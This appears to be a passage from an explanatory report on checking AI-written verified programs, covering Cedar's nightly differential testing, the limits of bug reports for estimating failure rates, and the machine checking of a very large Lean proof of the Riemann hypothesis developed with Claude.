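These were research systems, and their developers had little experience running them for real users. The unproved code in a mature product would probably have been tested more. But an AI-written program is also likely to be new, so its connecting code deserves close attention even if the proved part is much longer.

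### Cedar's nightly tests

Amazon's Cedar is a language for access rules, such as a rule that lets the finance team view invoices. Its developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, among other properties, that the model denies a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules allow it. The production version is in Rust, and no proof shows that it matches the model. Instead, Amazon compares the two every night on about 100 million random tests. Each test gives both versions the same rules and request, and if their answers differ, at least one version has a mistake.

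*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. Random testing, including tests of properties that didn't involve the model, found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. A team that relied only on the proofs would therefore have missed most of these bugs.

So many tests can find quite rare differences. Suppose the two versions disagree on one random test in 100 million. The probability that a whole night's tests miss the difference is

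> (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁸) ≈ 0.37.

After seven nights, it is about 0.001. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the generator can produce an input that triggers the bug. If the generator never writes rules longer than a certain length, the tests will never find a bug that needs a longer rule. The comparison also can't detect a misunderstanding that is built into both the model and the Rust code.

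This arrangement makes sense for a company that needs Rust's speed or already has a large product, but it gives only a statistical guarantee for the production code.

### Why these reports don't give a failure rate

The reports give good evidence about where faults occur. The faults in lean-zip were in unproved code and the runtime, those in CompCert were in the front end and the processor model, and most of those in the distributed systems were in connecting code. The reports are not enough to estimate what share of verified programs is free of bugs, because the programs are not a random sample. Researchers chose systems that were well known or whose developers had made strong claims, and tests that find nothing are less likely to be published. The number of bugs found also depends on how long people look.

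Even the number of runs in the lean-zip experiment doesn't give a failure rate for lean-zip. If N independent runs on typical inputs all succeed, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/N, since

> (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 when p ≈ 3/N.

For 105,823,818 runs, this would be one failure in about 35 million. But a fuzzer changes its inputs to reach new parts of the program, so its runs are neither independent nor typical. An attacker doesn't choose typical inputs either, and needs only one that works.

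### An unread proof of 17 million lines

Testing a finished program is separate from checking its proof, which can be far longer than any person could read. One mathematical proof gives an idea of how much a checker can handle. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

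Alpöge's exported proof takes up more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. That is about ten times the size of the Mathlib export, which Lean lists at 5.9 GB on the Kernel Arena website. Lean also lists the official kernel's time for checking the Mathlib export as 33.7 minutes.

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct." The certification covers the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge's library also contains a generalized version. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*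 (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved matches the statement in Mathlib.

Several checkers then accepted the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. The joint statement also names the official kernel, but ENTER.CO reported on November 22 that while this kernel had accepted every module separately, two further checks with it were still running. Lean4Lean also accepted every module, although five passed only after the tester raised its limit on computation steps.

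On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version proves the same results and also passed independent checks. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which covers events up to November 30, mentions minor technical objections but no documented error that would refute the proof.

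The people who checked this proof had a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts had reviewed, which the receiver of a new program usually lacks. The proof's size was a smaller obstacle. It took computing time and storage, but a receiver who finds a submission too large to keep or recheck can ask the generator for a shorter proof of the same theorem.
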